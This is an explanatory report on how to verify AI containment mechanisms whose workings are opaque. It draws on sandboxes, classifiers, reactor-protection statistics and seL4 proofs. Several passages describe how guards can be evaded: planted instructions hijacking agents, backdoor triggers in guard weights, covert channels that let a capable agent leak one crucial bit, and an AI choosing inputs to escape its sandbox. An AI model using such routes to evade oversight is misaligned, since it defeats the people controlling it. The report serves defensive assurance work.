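# Verifying AI containment mechanisms whose internal workings cannot be inspected

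## Containment mechanisms, the ways they can be opaque, and the kinds of evidence

A containment mechanism is anything people put around an AI system to limit what it can do, write or reach, whatever the system tries to do. It complements alignment, the effort to give a system good aims, because it has to work even where alignment has failed. Companies rely on containment daily, mostly around language models and agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and send requests over a network. Verifying a mechanism means finding good grounds for believing it will work. This becomes hard when the mechanism is opaque, meaning that the person who must vouch for it cannot see how it works or cannot understand what they see.

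The simplest mechanism is an isolated machine, or sandbox. For agents, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) defines sandboxing as restricting the environment in which each component runs. The component can access only part of the file system, has limited network access, and has no passwords or keys unless someone explicitly grants them.

An output filter scans what the model writes and blocks some of it, but does not limit what the model can access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built filters called Constitutional Classifiers to block detailed help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version required extra computation and made Claude refuse some harmless questions.

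An action checker screens commands the way a filter screens text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a newer mode in which a trained classifier checks each proposed action instead and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

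Filters and action checkers are both guards: they judge individual inputs, outputs or actions and block some of them. A sandbox puts things out of reach without judging them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A guard can let useful work through and stop the rest only if it can tell them apart. For text and code, that ability usually comes from a trained network, so guards, though more convenient than sandboxes, tend to have internal workings that nobody can read.

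### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem predates language models by decades. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives data to someone else's program, the "service", and wants to be sure that the service cannot pass the data to the service's owner. The service might be proprietary, so the customer might not be able to read its code. If the service produced wrong outputs, the customer could use them as evidence to claim compensation, but a leak would generally leave no sign.

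Some leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data into a file that the owner can open later, but others are harder to spot. Suppose the operating system refuses to let one program read a file while another writes to it. The service can then signal a bit by holding a file open or closing it. An accomplice program tries to open the same file and reads a refusal as one and a success as zero. Two more files act as clocks to keep sender and receiver in step, so the service can leak a stream of bits while only ever opening files for reading. The service can also encode data in the bill that it sends its owner, or vary how hard it works the computer so that another program notices the slowdown. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel, meaning one that was not intended to carry information at all. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* recounts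 how later researchers widened the term to include the use of shared storage, such as the file lock.

Total isolation, where the service may call no other program, would solve the problem but is impractical. Lampson therefore allowed the service to call a supervisor, roughly the operating system, which the customer trusts not to leak or help anyone else leak. Whoever writes the supervisor must then list and block every channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert ones seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

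Lampson's less demanding fallback was to accept some leakage and cap its rate. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that the cap gives less protection when the confined program can reason about what to send. An ordinary program is no more likely to leak the most damaging fact in a record than a random fragment. But if a capable AI agent and its receiver share a sense of which fact matters, the agent might use a single bit to reveal whether a person has a particular diagnosis, and limiting the number of bits would then no longer limit the harm.

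### Four kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, the onlooker's lack of technical training, and the nature of machine learning. An assessor can make up for a lack of training by hiring an expert, but the other two sources remain. Two further kinds of opacity also matter for containment.

*Learned* opacity affects trained networks. An assessor with white-box access can read a network's code, its weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity, and may still not know why the network does what it does. Anthropic's interpretability researchers introduce their work in the *Transformer Circuits Thread* by saying that "nobody really knows" how large language models work internally. The Constitutional Classifiers are opaque in this way, as are the much smaller networks of ACAS Xu, a system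 that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Some agent frameworks come with a proof that covers every action the AI could request. These frameworks are readable, but the models inside them have learned opacity.

*Withheld* opacity means that somebody understands the mechanism but does not share that knowledge. For example, engineers can prove isolation software correct line by line and still have to run it on a processor whose design the manufacturer keeps secret. The assessor can then test the processor only as a black box, by sending inputs and reading outputs. Statistical testing of a reactor's shutdown system treats the software as withheld even when the engineers could read it, because the calculation uses only inputs and results.

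With *remote* opacity, someone else runs the mechanism, and the assessor cannot tell whether what is running matches the description. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that test environments at an outside partner had live internet access. Anthropic had believed the environments were offline, and the partner did not know about the access either.

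*Adversarial* opacity is the worst case, in which the maker may have built the mechanism to fail. A guard could contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw planted to make it misbehave when a secret trigger appears. With other kinds of opacity the assessor only lacks information, but here someone may have arranged for the mechanism to pass its tests.

A mechanism can be opaque in several ways at once, and each kind of opacity needs its own remedy. An outsider assessing a company's filter usually faces weights that are both withheld and unintelligible. A confidentiality agreement would give the outsider access to the weights but would not make those several billion numbers intelligible. Checking the network connection would have exposed the problem in the partner's test environments, but it would not reveal a trigger hidden in a guard's weights.

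### What each kind of evidence can claim

Verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the mechanism must always or never do, because evidence has to support a definite claim. Some goals can be stated this precisely and others cannot. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the edge of an agent's sandbox that is meant to have two properties. The first, that no effect leaves the sandbox before the monitor releases it, is exact, and the paper derives a guarantee of it from the design. The second, that the monitor releases only what the user would want, depends on intentions that nobody can write down fully in advance, so the paper measures it instead. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, the monitor cut the rate of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%.

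Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a model of the system meets its specification, supports the broadest claim of any kind of evidence because it covers every input the model includes. It does not cover anything the model leaves out. Millen recalls finishing a proof that an experimental secure operating-system core obeyed the Bell–LaPadula model, a standard set of rules against secrets flowing down to less-cleared users. The core's designer then explained how a high-secrecy program could signal to a low-secrecy one by using up the disk quota. The proof could be correct despite this leak because models of that type describe who may access what and do not represent covert channels such as this one.

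The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the proof or test does not itself check. Reading it is often the quickest way to find out what a guarantee covers. For Hempel and colleagues, it consists of the isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer, and they require it to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough to validate. They leave escapes from the isolation layer and covert channels out of scope. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox for code that agents run. Its trusted base consists of the kernel (the core of the operating system), the sandbox's own supervisor and the software that hosts the agent, and its threat model excludes kernel vulnerabilities. An agent that escaped by breaking the kernel would therefore not violate any guarantee the designers had made.

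Testing provides less evidence than proof about the model, but more about the actual product. A long run of tests without a failure supports an estimate of the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective system fails when it is needed. The estimate holds only for the operational profile, the distribution of situations from which the testers drew their cases. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) stress how demanding this is, since testers must sample that distribution at random, judge every result correctly, and have reason to think that future situations will follow the same distribution.

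Attackers do not sample at random, so developers also use red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to make the mechanism fail before real adversaries do. The result covers only the attacks tried. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of human red-teaming in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method for extracting detailed answers to all the forbidden questions. This is evidence about how hard it is for people of that skill to find one in that much time, but it does not limit what a better attacker could find.

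An operating record, finally, covers the past, and only the failures that somebody noticed. Lampson's silent leak would leave a perfect one.

Anthropic published several of these kinds of evidence together for its action checker:

- In a study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers put one dangerous command into each session. The checker blocked 89% of these commands. The researchers chose them, so the figure is not a catch rate for whatever agents produce in ordinary use.
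- Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the checker for two weeks. After Anthropic had strengthened it, the share of attacks that it missed fell from 12% to 7%, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the rate on real traffic.
- Another firm made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models through planted instructions while the checker was on, and none succeeded. That sounds like the strongest result and is close to the weakest. With permission checks bypassed and no extra safeguards, the latest models fell for only 0.09% of attacks on average, which is less than one in 720, so the zero says very little about the checker. The attackers had also tuned their attempts to an older model. An adaptive attack, designed against this particular defence and revised in the light of its responses, would be a harder test.
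- Among real sessions that a safety system had already flagged, 2.4% of those using the checker contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 6.3% of those with human approval. Harm that the safety system failed to flag is in neither figure.

The usual way to combine such pieces is an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top claim rests on smaller claims, each of which rests on further claims or on evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that the evidence support a useful claim, such as "faults of this type are absent", along with a reason to believe it. A statement like "We carried out penetration testing to a given standard" only reports an activity. They also want the argument to have no gaps, and any remaining doubts to be written down and shown to pose negligible risk.

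### Whether trust requires seeing inside

Bloomfield and Rushby start from the failure rates expected of aircraft and other critical systems. A catastrophic fault in an airliner should occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Testing alone would take some 115,000 years to establish that, because n hours without failure give only about even odds of another n. Engineers can still establish it for aircraft because they examine the design, become confident that it contains few or no faults, and use testing to support that confidence. A trained network has no design to examine in this sense. Training produces its behaviour by experiment, so engineers lack this additional source of confidence.

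They conclude that the safety argument should depend as little as possible on opaque parts. For example, an AI may fly a drone if a conventional navigation system tracks its position and a conventional override keeps it inside a permitted block of airspace. Nobody has to understand the AI, because the guard is simple enough to understand completely. Safety engineers already handled bought-in components and "software of uncertain pedigree" in a similar way. The approach is harder to apply when the guard must itself interpret the world. A self-driving car's guard has to recognise pedestrians, which takes another trained network. A filter for dangerous chemistry needs one too, because the same recipe can be worded in endless ways. Stacking several opaque guards helps by an unknown amount. Two guards that each fail once in 10,000 times would fail together once in 100 million only if their failures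 were independent, and no feasible test can show that they are.

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that understanding how an AI system works is the wrong thing to require before permitting its use. Society lets a surgeon operate without any theory of how the surgeon's brain reaches a decision. It relies on examinations, supervised practice, a defined role, monitoring of results, liability, and a procedure for taking the licence away. They propose a similar approach for AI, in which permission covers one use of a system and can be revoked. That use should be independently checkable, monitored, and open to challenge by the people it affects, with a named party responsible for it. Strength in some of these requirements does not make up for the absence of another.

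They argue for tying permission to a particular use because AI's abilities are uneven. In one field experiment they cite, consultants did better with AI on many tasks, but on a task just beyond its abilities they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than colleagues working without it. They also doubt that inspecting a model's internals helps as much as people hope, citing a clinical study with a 53-point gap between how well a model's internal activity registered a hazard and how well its output responded. Anthropic's study illustrates a practical point as well, that a checker has to be compared with the alternatives. The checker missed 11% of the dangerous commands, far more than the one failure in a thousand that Bloomfield and Rushby associate with even weak assurance. Human testers asked to approve the same commands missed 86%. They were working in a mock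 environment and may have cared less than they would about their own code, but the gap is very wide. A sandbox would be easier to understand than either, but people may not keep it switched on. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

The comparison with surgeons works because a surgeon's failures are visible. Hospitals record whether patients recover, and a board can act before the harm has gone far. A revocable licence for a containment mechanism works only if someone can notice a failure, trace it to the mechanism and still be able to respond. A covert leak may never be noticed. Bloomfield and Rushby say that learning from failures and recovering from them does not directly address irreversible harm. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims inside a model, and that it is necessary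 wherever no other signal is reliable, but they deny that it should be a general requirement.

Much depends on how rarely a particular guard must fail, and nobody has settled that figure. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest one failure in a trillion for existential risks, but they call all such figures speculative and ask for proper hazard analysis before any are set. A revocable licence is probably enough for a checker that protects one programmer's backed-up files. But if a filter that keeps weapon instructions from the public misses once, revoking its licence may not undo the harm, and nobody has a simple, fully understood program that could replace it.

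## A reactor shutdown system judged by thousands of tests without a failure

A reactor protection system monitors temperature, pressure, neutron flux and other measurements, and shuts the reactor down when they leave their safe range. It does for a power station roughly what a containment mechanism does for an AI system. It rarely has to act, but it must work when something else has gone wrong. Nuclear engineers have argued since the 1980s about how far to trust software-based protection systems, and have given numerical answers.

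Much of the British argument was about Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast. A minister told MPs that it would have a computer-based primary protection system covering all faults and a secondary system without computers (Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, 1989). Betts and Welbourne (1992), in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*, explain that each system has four redundant channels and acts when two of them signal it to. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a 1991 answer that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator, would not consent to use of the primary system's software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

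### Good production and independent checks

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now does the inspectorate's job. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), bases a safety case on two "legs". The first is production excellence, which requires the supplier to show that it followed recognised standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. The second is independent confidence building, in which people unconnected with the supplier examine the finished product, preferably by different methods. The guide's earlier edition (2008) cites Sizewell B as a precedent. The independent methods used there included running the software on test cases and analysing its code with a tool called MALPAS.

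If one leg is very strong, ONR may ask less of the other, but both have to be sound. If the independent checkers find many faults, the operator has to correct them, go back through the production process to look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. This is because the supplier's way of working may have introduced other faults that nobody has found yet.

Testing was mainly part of the independent leg. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe a test programme planned for the second half of 1992 on a representative set of the equipment. Such a test simulates an accident, such as a loss of coolant or a pump failure, by feeding the equipment the signals that would result, and checks that it sends a shutdown signal. According to Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound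 for the probability of failure on demand*, the final version of the primary system went through 5,000 simulated demands. These supported the claim, at 99% confidence, that it would fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000.

### What 5,000 clean tests establish

Nobody needs to look inside the system to derive that figure. Suppose it fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability p. It then passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising an unbroken run of passes becomes. The tester chooses a confidence level C and rejects every value of p under which a clean run would have had a probability below 1 − C. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 1 − C, which gives

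p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly ln(1/(1 − C))/n. At 95% confidence this is ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. At 99% it is ln(100)/n, or about 4.6/n.

For Sizewell B, 4.6/5,000 is 0.00092, and the exact formula gives the same result to two significant figures. This is just below the claimed 1 in 1,000, for which about 4,600 tests would have been enough. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands would pass all 5,000 tests only about 7 times in 1,000.

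The 99% describes the method of testing, not the probability that this particular system is good enough, which would also depend on what the assessor had reason to believe before the tests.

ONR will not normally accept a claim of better than 1 failure in 10,000 demands for any single computer-based safety system. By the same calculation, supporting a claim at that limit takes about 46,000 tests without a failure at 99% confidence, or about 7,000 at the 50% level that risk modellers use for best estimates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote the same limit from a 1991 draft guide. ONR may accept a better figure if software engineering improves. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call it absurd to apply one limit to all systems, since some protection systems need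 only a few lines of code and air traffic control needs enormous distributed programs. The claim that anyone can justify depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

### One failure in a billion hours

The aircraft standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is far stricter. If a system runs continuously and fails at a constant rate r, its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−rt). After t hours without a failure, the upper bound on r is 4.6/t at 99% confidence. Showing that a system meets the aircraft standard would therefore take 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 525,000 years. At 95% confidence, it would take over 340,000 years.

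In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long a tester would expect to wait for a single failure. Their example system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

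Fixing faults as testing finds them does not make the approach workable, because the frequent faults show up first and the rest take longer and longer to appear. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. They calculate that, if the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the level a flight-control system would need, about 3 failures in a million billion inputs. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

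Their calculation gives 16 days instead of 1.14 million years if a system receives an input only once a month and a tester can simulate each input in a tenth of a second. Reactor protection comes close to this case because the system meets few real demands, and simulating one takes far less time than waiting for one. A filter in front of a popular language model faces far more demands. If it met 10,000 requests for weapon instructions and missed 1 in 1,000, it would let ten through.

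### Even odds, starting from ignorance

Many engineers find the confidence bound awkward because it does not give the probability that the system will survive its next year. Littlewood and Strigini estimate this probability with Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown failure rate r and revises them as evidence arrives.

To represent ignorance, they give every possible value of r the same weight. The chance of seeing t hours without failure is e^(−rt), so after such a run the weight on each value is proportional to e^(−rt). Scaled so that the weights add up to one, this is t·e^(−rt). For each r, the chance of surviving another s hours is e^(−rs). Averaging that over the assessor's revised beliefs gives

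∫ t·e^(−rt)·e^(−rs) dr = t/(t + s).

When s equals t, the probability is one half. This is the even-odds rule behind Bloomfield and Rushby's figure of 115,000 years for the aircraft standard. By the same formula, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has only a 1-in-1,001 chance of running for another million without one.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about how a system was built. They therefore ask what someone would have to believe in advance to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system had a 50% chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the assessor must already have put that chance at 46%, so the test hardly changed the estimate. Very high confidence after a feasible amount of testing has to come mostly from something other than the tests.

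### The chance that there are no faults at all

Evidence from the production leg comes from careful design, code review and proof, which are all attempts to remove faults. It does not show whether the remaining faults will cause a failure once in 10,000 demands or once in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that such evidence bears instead on the probability that the software has no faults that could make it fail, which they call the probability of perfection.

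Let q be that probability before testing, and suppose that a faulty system would fail on a fraction p of demands. A perfect system is certain to pass n tests and a faulty one passes them with probability (1 − p)^n. By Bayes' rule, the probability of perfection after n clean tests is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^n).

Thousands of clean tests can nearly rule out a frequent fault, but they provide almost no evidence against a very rare one. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% probability that the system is perfect and then sees 5,000 tests without a failure. If the feared fault would show up once in 1,000 demands, the probability of perfection rises to 99.3%. It rises to only 62% if the fault would show up once in 10,000 demands, and to 50.1% if it would show up once in a million.

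Small faults also do less harm, at least while demands arrive at random, and the two effects together limit the risk that remains after testing. The chance that the system is faulty, passes n tests and then fails on the next demand is (1 − q)·p·(1 − p)^n. Whatever p is, p(1 − p)^n never exceeds about 0.37/n, its value when p is 1/(n + 1). The chance of passing all n tests is at least q, so the probability that a system that has passed them fails on the next demand is at most about 0.37/n multiplied by (1 − q)/q. After 5,000 clean tests, this limit is below 1 in 100,000 for an assessor who began 90% sure that the system was perfect, but about 1 in 1,500 for one who began 10% sure.

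The prior matters even more over a long service life. A perfect system never fails, so the chance of surviving any number of further demands is at least q, the prior probability that the system is perfect, and the rule of even odds no longer applies. This argument applies only to a mechanism that could plausibly be perfect. Nobody believes that of a trained classifier, and if a guard's developers have already recorded misses, q is zero.

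### Why two channels do not multiply

Sizewell B needed much higher reliability than its primary protection system could provide alone. ONR's guide puts the requirement for the primary and secondary systems together at 1 failure in 10 million demands, typically 1 in 1,000 for the primary and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. The two figures can be multiplied only if the systems fail independently, and the justification relied on the claim that the secondary was simple hardware.

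ONR says that, despite significant research, it is still an open question whether the failure probabilities of two complex computer-based systems can be multiplied. The main reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure on an input suggests that the input is difficult and that a separately written program may fail on it too. Experiments with independently written versions found some gain in reliability, but much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would predict.

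Without assuming that the two channels fail independently, we can only add their numbers of tests together. Bishop and Povyakalo allow for the worst case, in which both channels always fail on the same demands. Suppose two different channels each pass 5,000 tests and the system fails only if both fail. With 99% confidence, the system's probability of failure per demand is then at most 4.6/10,000, or about 1 in 2,200. Multiplying the channels' separate bounds would have given less than 1 in a million.

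In 2010, Littlewood and John Rushby showed that probabilities for two channels can still be multiplied when one channel is "possibly perfect". Channel A fails on a fraction p of demands, and d is the probability that channel B contains any fault. The system fails only when both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is faulty. Whether B is faulty was settled when it was built, so it doesn't depend on which demand occurs. The chance that A fails and B is faulty is therefore p × d, and the system cannot fail more often than that. If p is 1 in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

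An assessor's doubts about the two channels may be connected, for example if both teams worked from the same mistaken description of an accident, and the assessor then has to add an allowance for this connection. The method also needs a channel B simple enough that it could credibly be perfect. If B is a second learned filter, d is 1 and the bound is no better than the bound for A alone. A small sandbox could serve as channel B if it stops the same harm.

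The designers of a newer reactor, the UK EPR, faced the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that its protection was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's. In its assessment of the design, ONR listed several matters to settle before nuclear construction could start, including revised reliability figures and the safety case for a newly introduced system without computers. ONR's *Hinkley Point C inspection ID 53101* (2024) found that this system, the station's back-up, was undergoing factory tests. ONR (2024) described the main protection system as large, complex and software-based.

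### Instruments whose makers keep the inside secret

This dependence on prior belief is a problem for an assessor who cannot see inside the system. British nuclear operators face it when they buy "smart" instruments, which are sensors, relays and controllers with a small built-in processor. Guerra, Butler and George explain in *Safety Demonstration of a Class 1 Smart Device* that these normally come as black boxes, because the software is valuable to its manufacturer and nuclear companies buy too few devices to have much leverage.

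Operators first ask the manufacturer for access. They use a questionnaire called Emphasis, with around 400 questions about how the manufacturer designed, built and checked the product. In a trial on a temperature transmitter, Guerra and colleagues spent three days at the manufacturer's premises going through its answers. They also analysed the source code and proved that one fairly complex function met its specification. They did not finish every analysis, because the trial was only meant to show that the approach was workable, but a willing manufacturer can evidently make a product much less opaque.

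ONR demands more evidence when an operator claims higher reliability. For the least critical class of instrument, an operator may do without the source code if it runs a wider range of tests. For the middle class, statistical testing may make up for missing code once the operator has made all reasonable attempts to get it. For claims better than 1 in 1,000, good practice is to analyse the code rigorously. British regulators therefore accept black-box evidence, mostly where they need only modest reliability.

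Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, describes how this works at the power company EDF Energy:

- Testers of motor protection relays showed a failure probability better than 1 in 100, with high confidence. The tests cost about £50,000–70,000 and took some two years, partly because of pandemic restrictions.
- A new controller for a pressure relief valve went through simulated pressure changes while testers compared it with the obsolete controller and a model. They found that it was wrongly configured, because they had lacked information about its internal control method.
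- Two devices in a chain were supposed to raise an alarm when strain changed too quickly. Testers could not run the chain as a whole, so they gave each device about 3,000 tests or more. One device missed some changes just beyond the alarm threshold because it rounded a time setting down to the nearest five seconds, which its documentation did not mention. They reconfigured it and ran a fresh set of tests without failure.

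These tests were useful for much more than the final figure they produced. A case study for REF 2021, Britain's assessment of university research, describes a similar result with software that controlled a turret. Statistical testing found every fault that standard techniques had found, and others that they had missed. But the undocumented rounding should worry anyone who hoped to start with a high probability that the software was perfect, because documents alone would not have revealed it.

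A supplier's track record gives only limited assurance about its next product. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor with no prior knowledge should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten flawless products, the next still has a 1-in-12 chance of being flawed, and even that figure assumes that it is like the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry still did not collect the evidence that would support stronger beliefs, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

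Access to a transmitter's source code closes part of this gap, but access to an AI guard's unreadable weights closes very little of it.

### Three assumptions, and an attacker who breaks one

All these calculations assume that the tests match real use, that the tests are independent of one another, and that someone notices every failure. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) takes these conditions from IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics.

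Tests of a reactor protection system meet the independence condition fairly easily. The system normally resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state and earlier tests cannot affect the result. An AI guard that takes a long conversation into account has no such fixed starting point. A thousand test prompts made by rewording ten originals also provide much less evidence than a thousand independent prompts.

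Failures are also easy to notice when every simulated accident should end in a shutdown, but harder when the right answer is a matter of judgement, as with a borderline chemistry question. Noticing them matters more now that computing is cheap. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* reports work on running the software on simulated hardware, which might allow enormous numbers of tests in parallel. Littlewood and Strigini warn that once tests are plentiful, the remaining doubt is whether the test equipment and the program that marks the results can be trusted. If the marking program misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles. If it always misses one type, a million clean tests give no bound on that type. Likewise, months without a noticed breach give no bound on any type of breach that always goes unnoticed.

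Matching the tests to actual use is the hardest condition to meet, and Bishop and Povyakalo calculate the effect of a mismatch. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, spread across five classes of demand in the proportions expected in service. This gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the probability of failure per demand, at 95% confidence. The rarest class is expected to make up 0.2% of demands, so it gets only six tests. If it actually makes up 10.2%, the bound rises to 4%, forty times as high. Another 300 tests of that class would have kept the bound to about 0.2%, and another 300 of every class would have kept it at 0.1%.

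Their remedy works for a reactor because engineers can list the types of accident and put limits on how common each might be, and accidents don't depend on which types were tested least. An intelligent attacker would look for the class with six tests and send only inputs from that class. At 95% confidence, six tests without a failure allow a failure probability of up to 39%. Even if every class received the full 4,600 tests, the attacker could still choose among the inputs within a class. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that software failures are repeatable, because the same sequence of inputs always produces the same failure. If a fault affects one input in a million, the failure probability is one in a million when demands arrive at random, but close to one when an attacker has found that input and sends it.

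The number of tests passed without a failure therefore does not measure protection against attack. Anthropic's 720 unsuccessful attempts to hijack its models would bound the success rate at about 0.4% if they were random draws from future attacks, but no one can sample attacks that have not been invented yet. Counting hours of red-teaming without a successful attack has the same problem. The AI system inside a containment mechanism may also choose the mechanism's inputs, if it is capable enough and tries to get out. The statistics still apply to accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, as long as the tests resemble the agent's ordinary work.

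### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A reactor test ends in a pass or a fail, and a narrow pass counts the same as a comfortable one. Tests of a language model can offer more information because the model chooses its words at random from a probability distribution. A model may answer a question safely on every trial and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering it dangerously. Erik Jones and colleagues used such small probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to estimate how often a model would misbehave across far more queries than anyone had tested.

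For each test query, the researchers estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the behaviour in question. Most of these probabilities are tiny. The danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers extrapolate from the highest values in the test sample. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and find that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They extend this line to forecast the highest probabilities in a large deployment.

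Suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 1,000,000, and 1 query in 1,000 has one above 1 in 1,000. Making the query ten times rarer has halved the number of zeros in the probability, from six to three. If this halving continues with each tenfold step, 1 query in 10,000 will have an elicitation probability above about 3%, and 1 in a million will have one above about 40%. A test of 1,000 queries might have produced no bad answer, but by this forecast a million queries would very probably produce one.

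The forecasts held for query volumes up to three orders of magnitude larger than those tested, and for behaviours including power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemical synthesis. This improves on pass-or-fail counting, where we can infer very little about the millionth query from 1,000 clean tests. But ten thousand test queries would still support a forecast for only ten million, and a widely used model handles billions.

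The method still depends on the assumption that caused the trouble above, that test queries come from the same distribution as those in use. It also assumes that rare failures are more extreme versions of the common near misses. A fault that depends on one particular phrase might leave every other elicitation probability unchanged, and the line would then fail to predict it.

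## Isolation software proved correct on hardware that must be trusted

Littlewood and Rushby's rule for multiplying two failure probabilities applies only when one channel is so simple that it might contain no faults. Among the mechanisms used to contain AI systems, the best candidate for that channel is isolation software, which keeps programs on the same computer separate. None of it is learned, and some of it is small enough that engineers have proved its code correct.

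The isolation software is a kernel or a hypervisor. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode and controls all the hardware. Other programs run in an unprivileged mode and have to call the kernel to open a file, get more memory or use the network. A hypervisor runs below the operating systems. It divides a physical machine into virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and controls which memory and devices each can reach. When an AI agent runs commands in a sandbox, a kernel or hypervisor enforces the sandbox's limits. An agent that exploited a fault in the kernel or hypervisor could exceed those limits.

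Mainstream kernels are too large for anyone to rule out faults. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, and a public vulnerability list shows about ten critical exploits a year for Linux. seL4, which Heiser helped create, is a microkernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It is this small because it keeps only the functions that need privileged mode and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs.

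### From the specification to the binary

The first seL4 proof, finished in 2009, shows that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The specification sets out how each call to the kernel may change the state of the system. Researchers wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, or program that checks every step against the rules of logic. Anyone who accepts the result can reason about the kernel from its specification alone.

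Proving 8,500 lines of C took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A mainstream kernel is about a thousand times larger, so a naive extrapolation gives a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. Proving the kernel in separate modules would reduce the effort, but nobody has proved a kernel of that size.

Code can implement a bad specification perfectly and still leak. The researchers therefore proved that the specification enforces three security properties, and these results carry over to the code:

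- Integrity: a program cannot modify data without authorisation.
- Availability: a program cannot interfere with other programs' access to their resources.
- Confidentiality: a program cannot learn other programs' information without authorisation.

The seL4 kernel is unusual in having no pool of memory to hand out, so a program whose request requires kernel memory must supply it from its own share. Programs on seL4 therefore cannot signal to each other by exhausting a shared pool, as they could with the disk quota in Millen's story. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the confidentiality proof covers all such storage channels inside the kernel.

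Processors run machine code, however, and the compiler that produces it from C has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably some bugs. The researchers built tools that examine the compiler's output and prove that this particular machine code behaves as the other proofs require, rather than trying to prove the compiler itself correct. RISC-V International (2021) announced this result for 64-bit RISC-V processors, where the guarantee holds even if the compiler is untrusted. The check would therefore also expose a flaw planted in the compiler to change the kernel's behaviour.

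These theorems apply only to a correctly configured kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that integrity requires isolated components to have no write access to each other, and that confidentiality holds between the kernel's security domains, not between arbitrary threads. If an operator put an agent and an untrusted program in the same domain, there would be no proof that the two could not exchange information.

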